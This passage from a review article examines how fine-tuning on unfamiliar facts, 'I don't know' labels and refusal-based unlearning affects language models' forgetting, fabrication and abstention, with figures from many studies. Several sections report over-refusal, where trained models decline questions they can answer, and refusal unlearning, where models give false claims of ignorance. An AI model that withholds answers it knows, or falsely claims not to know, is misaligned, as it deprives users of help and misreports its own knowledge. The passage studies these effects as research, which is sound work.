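### Three explanations for the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tested three possible causes. The first is imitation, in which the model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant fact. The second is capacity, where new facts push out old ones because the model has limited room. The third is interference, in which learning a fact about one thing disturbs what the model has stored about similar things.

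To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and the training were otherwise the same, and the number of invented places ranged from a thousand to a million.

The models learned every invented fact in both versions. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points from its peak, compared with 0 to 4 points at every scale with random identifiers. Accuracy on the known facts in the training set stayed at 90% or above, so a general loss of ability does not explain the difference.

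Simple versions of the capacity and imitation accounts predict similar damage from name-like places and identifiers. A million facts take up room whatever their subjects are called, and both sets train the model to give answers it had no way of knowing. Only the interference account predicts that the names should matter. With a million facts, name-like places caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting and identifiers caused about 4, and it made little difference whether the countries given as answers were real, invented or random labels.

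Kaplan and colleagues then varied the resemblance in steps by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

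| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that interference is the main cause of damaged recall. Imitation could still be a cause of guessing, because the test questions covered only places the model knew. A model trained on random identifiers might also have learned to make up countries only for such identifiers, which these questions would not have shown.

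### How learning one fact can overwrite another

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, a table of numbers that links subjects to answers. Each subject *x* has a list of numbers **k**ₓ, its key, and each answer *y* has a list **u**ᵧ. The memory **W** is the sum, over all stored facts, of the answer's list multiplied by the subject's key:

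**W** = Σ **u**(answer) **k**(subject)ᵀ

To recall a fact about subject *x*, the model multiplies **W** by the subject's key, **k**ₓ, and scores each possible answer *y* as **u**ᵧ · **Wk**ₓ. It gives the answer with the highest score, which for Milan should be "Italy".

Now suppose that the model trains on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*. To a first approximation, one training step adds this to the memory:

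Δ**W** = η(**u**ₐ − **ū**)**k**ⱼᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and **ū** is the average of the answer lists, weighted by how probable the model currently thinks each answer is. The step makes *a* more likely for subject *j*. But it changes the shared table, so it also changes the scores for every older subject *h*:

change in score of *y* for *h* = η × [**u**ᵧ · (**u**ₐ − **ū**)] × (**k**ⱼ · **k**ₕ)

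The part in square brackets depends on the answers and is the same for every old subject. The last part, the overlap between the new key and the old one, determines which old facts the step disturbs. Bergadena's key is similar to Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. If "Greece" then scores higher than "Italy", the model no longer places Milan in Italy. For a random identifier placed in Greece, the bracketed part is just as large, but the identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so the score of "Greece" for Milan rises less.

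Over many new facts, these pushes partly cancel out and leave a fluctuation. Its size depends on *S*, the sum of the squared overlaps, which equals the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Let *m* be the right answer's lead over the runner-up before fine-tuning, and *d* the length of each key. The chance of forgetting then rises as this ratio falls:

*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*))

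Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, their similarity to old ones and the learning rate. Facts with a large lead should be safer, which fits the greater forgetting among MaybeKnown facts.

The formula ranks the random identifiers and the name-like places in the wrong order if the similarities in the table above are used as the overlaps. A million random identifiers would have an *S* of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places could reach 10,000 at most, because no similarity exceeds 1. The formula would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, and the name-like places caused a drop of 10.3. The overlap that affects recall must be much smaller than the measured similarity, perhaps because all names share some features that don't help tell them apart. Kaplan and colleagues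 present the account as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting and don't predict amounts. They also acknowledge that the derivation assumes a different answer for every new fact, while their invented places shared a limited set of countries.

### When the damage starts

In PaLM 2-S, the harm appeared late, as the model learned the Unknown answers. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that it appeared much earlier in small models. The researchers trained these models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, so they controlled everything a model had seen.

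The models learned in three phases. They quickly learned overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Performance then stalled while they developed the attention patterns that link a person's name to a requested attribute. Finally, they learned facts about individuals. At about the same time, they began to make overconfident, wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data, although they were less confident about these people than about those they had seen. A tendency to guess can therefore develop during pretraining.

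Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial fall. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared rarely in pretraining did not cause this collapse, and accuracy on them rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

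Differences in set-up may explain why the damage appeared earlier in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. Gekhman and colleagues' model first had to learn how to answer questions, and the resulting gain may have hidden any early harm. Zucchet and colleagues' model had no such gain, because its fine-tuning texts had the same form as its pretraining texts. It was also much smaller, with 44 million parameters, and was trained only on biographies. It is therefore less certain that stopping early avoids the harm than the PaLM experiment alone would suggest.

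The two sets of experiments largely agree on the cause. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning. They also reproduced the collapse in a small network with no attention, which suggests that it originates in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a language model that process each position separately and seem to store many of its facts.

### How far the damage spreads

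*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also used invented people, but added them to an existing model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. An extra round of pretraining covered about 2,000 of these people and left 1,000 others unknown to the model. The baseline model was then fine-tuned on four types of question, all about known people. Four other models were each fine-tuned on one type about unknown people and the other three about known people.

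After three epochs, accuracy on the question type trained with unknown people was on average 29 points lower than the baseline's, a loss of more than half. Accuracy was only 1.5 points lower on the other three types and 3.5 points lower on real questions from EntityQuestions. The test used people described in the model's training text, so these were failures of recall. However, the 29-point gap may overstate the harm, because only the baseline had been trained to answer that type of question using facts it had already learned.

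The mix of known and unknown people within each type affected accuracy more than the overall share of unknown facts. As long as a type's examples included some known people, accuracy fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown people dominated. When Dang and colleagues removed the known people, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. A fine-tuning set with few unfamiliar facts overall could therefore still do harm if all its examples of one type are unfamiliar.

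They also tested whether harm spreads through similar meaning or similar wording. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested it on differently phrased questions about known people. The drops below are relative to a model trained on questions about known people.

| Test question compared with the trained one | Shared wording | Fall in accuracy |
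|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar words, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different words, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Errors depended mostly on shared wording and only slightly on shared meaning. Asking whether the birth year is even, which reuses most of the words, produced far more errors than completely rephrasing the original question. Researchers testing for spillover can therefore choose word overlap in advance as their measure of similarity. The result also suggests that damage from training on short trivia questions will show up more on other short trivia questions than on longer, differently worded requests, although Dang and colleagues did not test open-ended writing.

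Dang and colleagues link the errors to attention. Models trained on unknown people paid less attention to the person's name when producing the answer, and the size of this drop correlated with the loss of accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, saw stable attention. To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, Dang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers, and errors fell on the affected type and on real questions. But the output of those layers also depends on the feed-forward layers beneath them, so the penalty may have limited changes in both. Attention probably contributes to the errors in this model, but the experiment does not show that the damage begins there.

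### Remedies that preserve old facts

Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, is to finish training with some known facts. They trained a model first on unknown people only, then on known people, who made up the last 20% of the training examples. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and was higher than when the same examples were shuffled together. The remedy also helped with types of question that the added examples did not cover. A few facts about other people could hardly restore erased ones, so much of the knowledge that seemed lost must still have been in the model, which had become worse at retrieving it.

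Kaplan and colleagues tried to prevent the loss. In self-distillation, they trained the model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the format, then saved a frozen copy. They next trained the model on known and new facts together, penalizing it whenever its next-word probabilities moved away from the copy's. They also tried updating only some of the layers.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts recalled |
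|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard, known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 and still let the model learn nearly all the new facts. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, as the interference account predicts. That penalty limits the total change without distinguishing between stored facts, whereas comparison with the frozen copy's probabilities directly reveals when "Greece" starts to become more likely relative to "Italy".

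Training only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which suits a developer who wants to teach only a format or a style. In the larger models, updating all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and getting the same protection required updating just one component of the attention layers. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, offered little protection. At the best LoRA setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 94.8% of the new facts and recalled 83.4% of the old ones.

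Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers written by another model. With standard training, accuracy on 229 well-known facts rose from 82% to 86.9%, then fell to 79.5% by the end. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. A judge model rated responses after self-distillation about as highly as those after standard training, and responses after attention-only training slightly lower.

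The Alpaca result shows that the problem can arise with ordinary training data, but the effect is small. The final score after standard training was six questions below the starting score. The larger drop of 7.4 points is measured from the highest score in any of the three runs, and that score was probably partly due to luck.

### Removing or marking unfamiliar claims

A developer can also change the training answers. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, did this for long answers written by people. They split each answer into claims and estimated how uncertain the base model was about each one from the probability it gave to alternative words that would contradict the claim. They treated the most uncertain quarter of claims as unfamiliar. Their first method, UNIT-cut, removes these claims and has another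 model rewrite the rest into a fluent answer. Their second, UNIT-ref, keeps the original answer and lists the uncertain claims at the end.

UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in all 16 combinations of model and training data, both in biographies and in descriptions of things that have no Wikipedia page. The gains were larger for Llama 3.1 8B than for Qwen 2.5 14B. These are the results for models trained on the full set of LFRQA, a collection of long answers to questions in seven subject areas:

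| Model | True claims in biographies, original answers | True claims in biographies, UNIT-cut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 49.6% | 54.4% |

The responses also became less informative. A judge model compared each response with one from a reference model and chose the more informative, ignoring accuracy. For the biographies in the table, Llama's informativeness score fell from 15.6 to 10.0 and Qwen's from 47.5 to 39.7. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from saying less. UNIT-cut also replaced an answer with an apology if every claim in it was uncertain, so the training data contained some abstentions.

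Even so, removing claims from the training answers made the models' long responses more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on shorter answers increases fabrication. The result is not conclusive, because Wu and colleagues specifically removed unfamiliar claims and did not test removing the same amount of familiar material.

They trained for only three epochs, well short of the point at which PaLM 2-S began to lose accuracy. The difference may arise because their biography test includes details the models never knew. A model might learn to supply such details after seeing a few examples, long before it has memorised enough new facts to damage its recall of old ones.

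UNIT-ref left the accuracy and detail of the main answer about the same, and its lists of doubtful claims were only slightly useful. The lists scored between 48.7% and 55.4% on a measure of how well they flagged false claims and left true ones alone, where random flagging scores 50%. Even the best possible cut-off on the same uncertainty scores would rarely have scored above 65%, because a model can be confident about a false claim.

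Becker and colleagues compared two ways of rewriting training answers. Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own responses and checks them against outside sources. Recall Rewrite keeps only the claims that the base model can recall consistently. Recall Rewrite reduced fabrication most and also improved refusals on UnknownBench, a separate test. Even a true claim is apparently a poor training target if the model cannot recall it reliably.

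*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Seal, a method that leaves the training answers unchanged but adds a rejection token to the model's vocabulary. Ordinary training pushes the model to give a high probability to every word of the correct answer. With Seal, the model can put probability on the rejection token when the next word does not fit what it knows. When the model later writes a response, Seal penalises words at points where the rejection token is probable. Huang and colleagues report that three models of different sizes fabricated less on six sets of questions, with both short and long answers, and still followed instructions well.

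### Guessing at questions the model never knew

Gekhman and colleagues' main test could not detect new guessing either, because their model answered every question unless its training included "I don't know".

*SEAT* (2025) describes a model that, before fine-tuning, acknowledged that it did not know the answers to questions beyond its knowledge. After conventional fine-tuning on a separate set of new facts, it gave confident, made-up answers to those questions instead. *SEAT* proposes that fine-tuning shifts the internal representations associated with abstaining.

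This supports the claim that training on unfamiliar facts increases guessing and damages recall. It doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the unfamiliar facts and how much from repeated training to answer every question. Researchers could help separate these causes by using Kaplan and colleagues' two training sets on a model that already abstains. If the model stopped abstaining after training on known facts alone, the unfamiliar facts could not be the cause.

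## Experiments that train models to say "I don't know"

In a side test within a study of training on new facts, Gekhman and colleagues replaced unfamiliar answers with "I don't know". Errors stopped rising late in training, but the model also gave fewer right answers. Other researchers have trained models specifically to say "I don't know", and their experiments bear most directly on the claim that abstention training raises fabrication elsewhere. Most tested the trained model only on more short questions, so there is little direct evidence about other outputs.

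### The standard recipe

R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early version of the common method: test the model, relabel the questions it misses as "I don't know", and fine-tune. It tests each question once and treats a wrong answer as a sign that the model doesn't know. Some later papers that use R-Tuning for comparison replace the answer with an abstention, while others keep the correct answer and add an expression of uncertainty after it, so they still train the model on unfamiliar facts.

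Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, asked the model each question ten times and counted it as known only if all ten responses were right. They trained the model to answer known questions with one of its own correct responses, and all other questions with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge. The model could therefore already give every factual answer in its training set, so unfamiliar facts can't have caused any side effects.

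They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on about 79,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on 11,313 others. They also trained copies of the Llama model on labels made for Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B. Every column in the table except the last gives shares of all test questions. The last column is calculated from the columns for right and wrong answers.

| Source of the labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained, known | Abstained, unknown | Error rate among attempts |
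|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 3.3% | 27.7% | 50.7% | 15.3% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 8.9% | 1.7% | 36.4% | 53.1% | 16.2% |

The original model almost never abstained. With its own labels, the trained model was wrong on only 6.0% of all questions, and Cheng and colleagues report that it was much more accurate than the original model on the questions it attempted. But it also declined to answer 43% of the known questions, which were those it had earlier answered correctly ten times out of ten. Known questions made up about 45% of the test. The results for unknown questions also make the method look better than it is, because a question that the model got right nine times out of ten counts as unknown.

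Labels borrowed from other models made over-refusal worse. After training on Mistral's labels, the model declined 61% of the questions it knew, and after training on Baichuan's, it declined 81%. Its error rate on the questions it attempted hardly changed.

Preference training recovered some of the lost answers. Cheng and colleagues trained the model to prefer a correct answer over "I don't know" on questions it knew, and to prefer "I don't know" over its own answer when that answer was wrong. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, while proper abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

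Cheng and colleagues also claim that abstention transfers to questions from other sources. The first of their two tests used Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. The trained model answered 15.9% correctly and properly declined 54.0%. The original model, when prompted to admit ignorance, answered 19.8% correctly and properly declined 41.7%. The trained model's remaining 30.1% combines wrong answers with false "I don't know" answers, so neither error rate can be calculated.

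The second source, ALCUNA, contains questions about entities invented by altering the attributes of real ones. No model can know the answers, so every answer is a fabrication, and the overall error rate is the share of questions answered. It was 8.3% for the prompted original model and 2.0% for the trained one. Fabrication therefore fell on another type of question, but the ALCUNA questions also require only short answers, and the experiment did not include longer writing.

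### Labels that ignore what the model knows

The borrowed labels were imperfect, but they were still informative, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Kang and colleagues tested what happens when the labels carry no information about the model's knowledge. They asked Llama 2 7B each of a set of trivia questions 12 times and called a question unfamiliar if more than six responses were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the same data:

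- the true answer to every question
- "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions and the true answer for the rest
- the same number of "I don't know" labels as in the second version, placed without regard to familiarity

On new trivia questions, the first two models gave mostly correct answers when the material was familiar. As it became less familiar, the first gave more wrong answers, while the second increasingly said "I don't know". The third model's behaviour did not vary with familiarity. It had learned how often to abstain but not when, as the blind-guess formula predicts for labels placed at random. Since it was trained on as many abstentions as the second model, the difference between them comes from which questions were labelled "I don't know".

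Poorly targeted "I don't know" labels can still appear to work, because even random abstention lowers the overall error rate. For example, a hypothetical model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly. If it abstains on 30 at random, it loses about 18 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, leaving 42 correct and 28 wrong. Its overall error rate falls from 40% to 28%, but its error rate among attempted questions stays at 40%. If the 30 abstentions instead replace 25 wrong answers and 5 correct ones, the overall rate falls to 15% and the rate among attempted questions falls to 21%. The rate among attempted questions shows whether the model has learned to distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

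Training on the random labels reduced correct answers and left much of the guessing in place, which is bad for the developer but isn't evidence of new fabrication. Kang and colleagues reported wrong answers as a share of all responses at each level of familiarity, so their figures correspond to the overall error rate. They tested these three models only on the type of question used in training.

### Fabrication in biographies and on other datasets

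*HypoTermInstruct*, by Uluoglakci and Temizel, is the most direct test of spillover. Its training set contains 11,151 questions about terms that do not exist, with 31,487 responses that teach a model to acknowledge uncertainty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B in 100 configurations each. Each configuration had a control that was identical except that general instruction examples replaced the questions about invented terms, for a total of 400 runs.

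The trained models improved on a test of invented terms, with median gains between 1.4% and 26.5%. FActScore, the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports, rose by 0.5% to 0.6%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, fell by about 0.3%. Instruction following and safety hardly changed.

Biographies are very different from questions about made-up terms, so if abstention training generally increased fabrication, FActScore should have fallen. It rose slightly, but the gain is too small to be strong evidence. A few extra refusals could produce it if the scoring treated refusals as fully supported, as Becker and colleagues' did. The control runs may also have contained more unfamiliar facts, because the new questions replaced general examples that could have included some. Like an error rate among attempts, FActScore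 is a proportion, in this case the share of claims that are supported, so it does not show whether the total number of false claims changed.

The only sign of harm is a loss on MMLU of at most three questions in a thousand, which could reflect slight damage to recall.

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, tested transfer between four sets of questions: trivia, biomedicine, search queries and questions about encyclopedia passages. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct and decided where to put the "I don't know" labels without checking any answers. For each question they generated ten responses and grouped those that meant the same thing. If *n*ᵢ responses fall in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

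SE = −Σ (*n*ᵢ/10) ln(*n*ᵢ/10), summed over the groups.

Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten responses have the same meaning, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Grouping by meaning matters for full sentences because a confident model may phrase the same answer in ten ways. Questions with entropy above a chosen threshold were given "I don't know" as their target, and the rest were given the model's usual answer.

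Tjandra and colleagues scored each model by its distance from one that answers everything correctly. With *C* right answers and *W* wrong ones out of *N* questions, the distance is

AED = √[(*W*² + (*N* − *C*)²) / (2*N*²)].

Lower is better. These are the averages:

| Answers and test questions | Original model | R-Tuning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same dataset as training | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.364 |
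| Sentences, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.406 |
| A few words, same dataset as training | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.428 |
| A few words, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.473 |

R-Tuning did worse than no training on sentence-length answers, but this does not necessarily mean that it increased fabrication, because the distance also grows when a model declines questions it could have answered. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, for a distance of 0.40. If training leaves it with 40 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 45 abstentions, the distance rises to 0.44 even though the number of wrong answers has fallen by more than half.

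The overall error rate can never exceed the distance, because *W* can never exceed *N* − *C*, and it equals the distance when a model attempts every question. If the original model attempted everything, it got 42.5% of the sentence-length questions from other datasets wrong on average, while the model trained with semantic entropy got at most 40.6% wrong. In that case, the overall error rate fell on sources the model had not trained on, but these scores are not enough to calculate the error rate among the questions it attempted.

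The reduction of up to 30.1% in "hallucination rates" that the paper describes is a fall in the distance compared with a variant of R-Tuning that performed badly. Compared with the original model, the distance fell by about 4% on the same questions. When writing sentence-length answers to TriviaQA questions, models trained on the other three datasets did worse than the original model, with distances of 0.210 to 0.223 against 0.192. The original model already got most of those questions right, so training could remove few errors and risked losing many right answers.

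The "long" answers in this experiment were single sentences, and Tjandra and colleagues leave paragraphs and biographies to future work. The result therefore extends the evidence to other subjects but hardly to longer outputs.

### The cost in right answers

Abstention labels could also make a model less accurate on the questions it still answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares the same model trained with and without the labels. In its method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the pretrained model answers each training question five times, and the examples it gets right more often receive more weight. If *s* is the share of correct answers, the weight is (5*s* + 1)/6, which ranges from 1/6 for an example the model never gets right to 1 for one it always gets right.

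For questions the model never got right, the target is the correct answer followed by a special "I don't know" marker. The model therefore learns to answer first and then add the marker if necessary. The comparison version uses the same weights but no marker.

The main tests used Llama 3.2 3B and three question sets: HaluEval (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and SciQ (science). The second and third columns below come directly from the paper's accuracy figures. The last two are calculated from those figures and the paper's figures for how often right and wrong answers carried the marker.

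| Test | Wrong, trained without markers | Wrong, trained with markers | Wrong and unmarked, trained with markers | Error rate among unmarked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 69.5% | 70.2% | 30.8% | 53.8% |
| MedQA | 78.9% | 81.5% | 39.9% | 73.3% |
| SciQ | 34.1% | 37.4% | 29.1% | 32.6% |

The model trained with markers was wrong slightly more often on all three tests, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. It answered every question, so abstention cannot explain the difference, and it may have lost some recall. A second model, Qwen 2.5 3B, lost 1.2 points of accuracy on average but gained 0.6 on SciQ. The changes are small, and the paper does not track which individual answers the model lost.

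For a reader who disregards marked answers, though, the training reduced fabrication on both measures of error. On HaluEval, the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly without marking the answer fell from 69.5% to 30.8%. The error rate among unmarked answers fell from 69.5% to 53.8%. The improvement on SciQ was much smaller because the model marked only 22% of its wrong answers there.

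Replacing the whole answer with the marker reduced accuracy far more, to 21.2% on HaluEval, 7.5% on MedQA and 52.7% on SciQ. Every abstention counts as a failure to answer correctly, so these figures measure how many right answers the user loses but not whether the model fabricated more.

In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on questions about rivers in the United States, replacing its incorrect answers in the training data with "I don't know". Accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.6% after training. The abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was 56.7%, which they describe as barely better than chance.

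Accuracy fell just as far, to 8.5%, in a second copy of the model trained to give factual answers, so the drop is not evidence against abstention labels in particular. The before-and-after comparison is also unreliable, because the original model was scored on 7,839 questions and the trained models on 17,725. Each result comes from a single run.

The figure of 56.7% is also hard to interpret because Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate only when their database of river facts does not support an answer. If the database contains the length of a river and the model does not know it, "I don't know" counts as a mistake. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the model recognised the limits of its own knowledge. The precision of random abstention depends on how many of the questions have answers in the database, so 50% is not the right comparison. Ackermann and Emanuilov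 tested this model only on rivers and reported neither its overall error rate nor its error rate on the questions it attempted.

### Declining and answering in the same response

So far, every response has counted as either an answer or an abstention. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) found that training can produce many responses that are both. An invented example is "The photo doesn't show who owns the car, but it belongs to the man standing beside it." They studied models that answer questions about images, using 900 questions that the images could not settle.

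The researchers trained three models on 10,000 examples. Another model labeled each response as an answer or a refusal, and separately flagged any that contained elements of both.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after SFT | Mixed before | Mixed after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 1.8% | 27.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 1.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

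After training, InternVL3-2B's responses to unanswerable questions almost always included a refusal, but more than a quarter of them also included an attempt to answer. When the untrained models were instead told to refuse if the image lacked the evidence, refusals rose to between 41% and 65%, and only 1.0% to 5.3% of responses mixed a refusal with an answer. The mixing therefore seems to come from the training, perhaps because the models learned the wording of a refusal without fully learning to withhold the answer.

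Even so, the models gave fewer unsupported answers overall. Before training, InternVL3-2B's main label was "answer" for 86.1% of the questions. After training, it was 12.3%, or at most 40.2% if every mixed response is counted as an answer. Counting mixed responses this way gives at most 26.8% for InternVL3-8B and 22.8% for Qwen after training, down from at least 73.4% and 65.3%. These overall rates slightly overstate fabrication, because about a third of the questions were subjective or philosophical, and an answer to one of those need not be false.

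Preference training had less consistent effects. In InternVL3-8B, one method, direct preference optimisation, raised refusals only from 26.6% to 31.1%, and mixed responses stayed rare. In Qwen, the same method raised refusals to 88.7%, and mixed responses reached 24.1% when the prompt also asked for refusals.

Suresh and colleagues also tested the trained models on two other kinds of task. The models refused none of 176 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on a general test of questions with images did not change detectably, so the training did not cause blanket refusal. But the researchers checked the descriptions only for refusals, not for false statements, so the experiment does not show whether the training affected fabrication in ordinary descriptions.

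### When the wording gives the answer away

A model can do well on an abstention test without detecting its own ignorance, if the questions that call for "I don't know" are worded differently from the rest. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with questions a household robot might be asked about rooms it has seen. Human annotators rewrote 1,636 answerable questions so that the robot should abstain. "What is on the white cabinet?", for example, has no single answer in a room with several white cabinets.

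They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this kind of data, then repeated the training with randomised images and with no images. They also trained two simple classifiers on the text alone. In the table, recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a system abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were correct.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9% | 77.7% |
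| Fine-tuned with images | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Fine-tuned with randomised images | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Fine-tuned on text alone | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Small language model used as a classifier | 86.1% | 84.1% |

The white cabinet question can be answered in some rooms but not in others, yet seeing the room made almost no difference. Words such as "who" and "design" were enough to predict most abstentions. The fine-tuned model also gave identical responses to the same question in different rooms, even when it should have answered in one and abstained in the other.

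By the overall measure, fabrication on unanswerable questions fell from 73.1% to 16.7%. This fall would probably disappear if the questions were worded differently, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model on other types of question. A model that relies on cues in the wording would probably decline answerable questions that contain them and keep guessing at unanswerable questions that don't. The training would then be less useful than the test suggests, but it would not have caused the guessing, which the model already did before.

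Cheng and colleagues' recipe is less exposed to this problem because each label depends on whether one particular model could answer the question. They chose these labels so that the model would use its own knowledge instead of learning patterns in the questions. Some patterns may remain, for instance if the model can't answer most questions about a certain sport. The questions about invented terms in *HypoTermInstruct* may also contain an obvious cue, since an unfamiliar word alone could trigger the cautious response.

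A model trained to abstain when it doesn't know the answer may also fail to recognise questions that nobody can answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested its method on SelfAware, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer. The trained model put its marker on 42.0% of the answerable questions but only 16.2% of the unanswerable ones, so it answered 83.8% of the unanswerable questions without a marker. It did better on two other sets, marking about 67% of the unanswerable questions, although it also marked about half of the answerable ones. The paper gives no matching figures for the model before training, so these results show that abstention transferred incompletely to other types of question, but not whether fabrication rose.

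Researchers disagree about how far abstention transfers between subjects. Zhang and colleagues argued that the ability R-Tuning teaches does not depend on the task. The survey by Wen and colleagues contrasts this with Feng and colleagues' finding that models tuned to abstain struggled to generalise to other subjects. The results on search queries and invented entities support some transfer, at least among short factual questions. However, the robot study shows how a model could score well without learning anything that would transfer.

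## Experiments that train models to refuse chosen topics

Developers sometimes train a model to refuse to discuss something it knows, such as a private person's details or the text of a copyrighted book. If the refusal is "I don't know", it is false, whereas in most abstention experiments that answer was true. Training on it might therefore teach the model to say false things more generally. The blind-guess account doesn't apply here because it covers only unfamiliar examples.

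### Three ways to make a model forget

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Retraining from scratch without the material would be cleaner, but it costs too much for a large model. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, built a test of unlearning around 200 famous people. A model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who played Jack Torrance in the film. There are three main approaches:

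- Suppression makes true text about the person less likely, without specifying what the model should say instead.
- Refusal training fine-tunes the model to answer questions about the person with a sentence such as "I do not know the answer."
- Counterfactual training teaches invented replacements, for example that King was born in Beijing.

Jin and colleagues found that refusal training usually led models to refuse questions about the person, while the other two approaches tended to produce wrong answers. Some fabrication about the deleted subject may be hard to avoid. *Position* (2026) points out that even a model retrained without the material may give plausible wrong answers because it lacks the evidence.

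Refusal training seems to leave most of the facts in the model. Jin and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the response.

| Subject | Form of question | Before | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person to forget | Direct question | 76.4 | 13.4 |
| The person to forget | Fill in the blank | 85.9 | 72.7 |
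| Related subjects | Direct question | 85.3 | 45.6 |
| Related subjects | Fill in the blank | 95.6 | 86.9 |

If training had erased the facts, both forms would have suffered about equally, so most of the loss on related subjects probably comes from false "I don't know" answers rather than damaged recall. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that also handle images, warns that checking only whether the target answer has disappeared can miss both fabrication and knowledge the model still has but refuses to give.

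### A direct test of spillover

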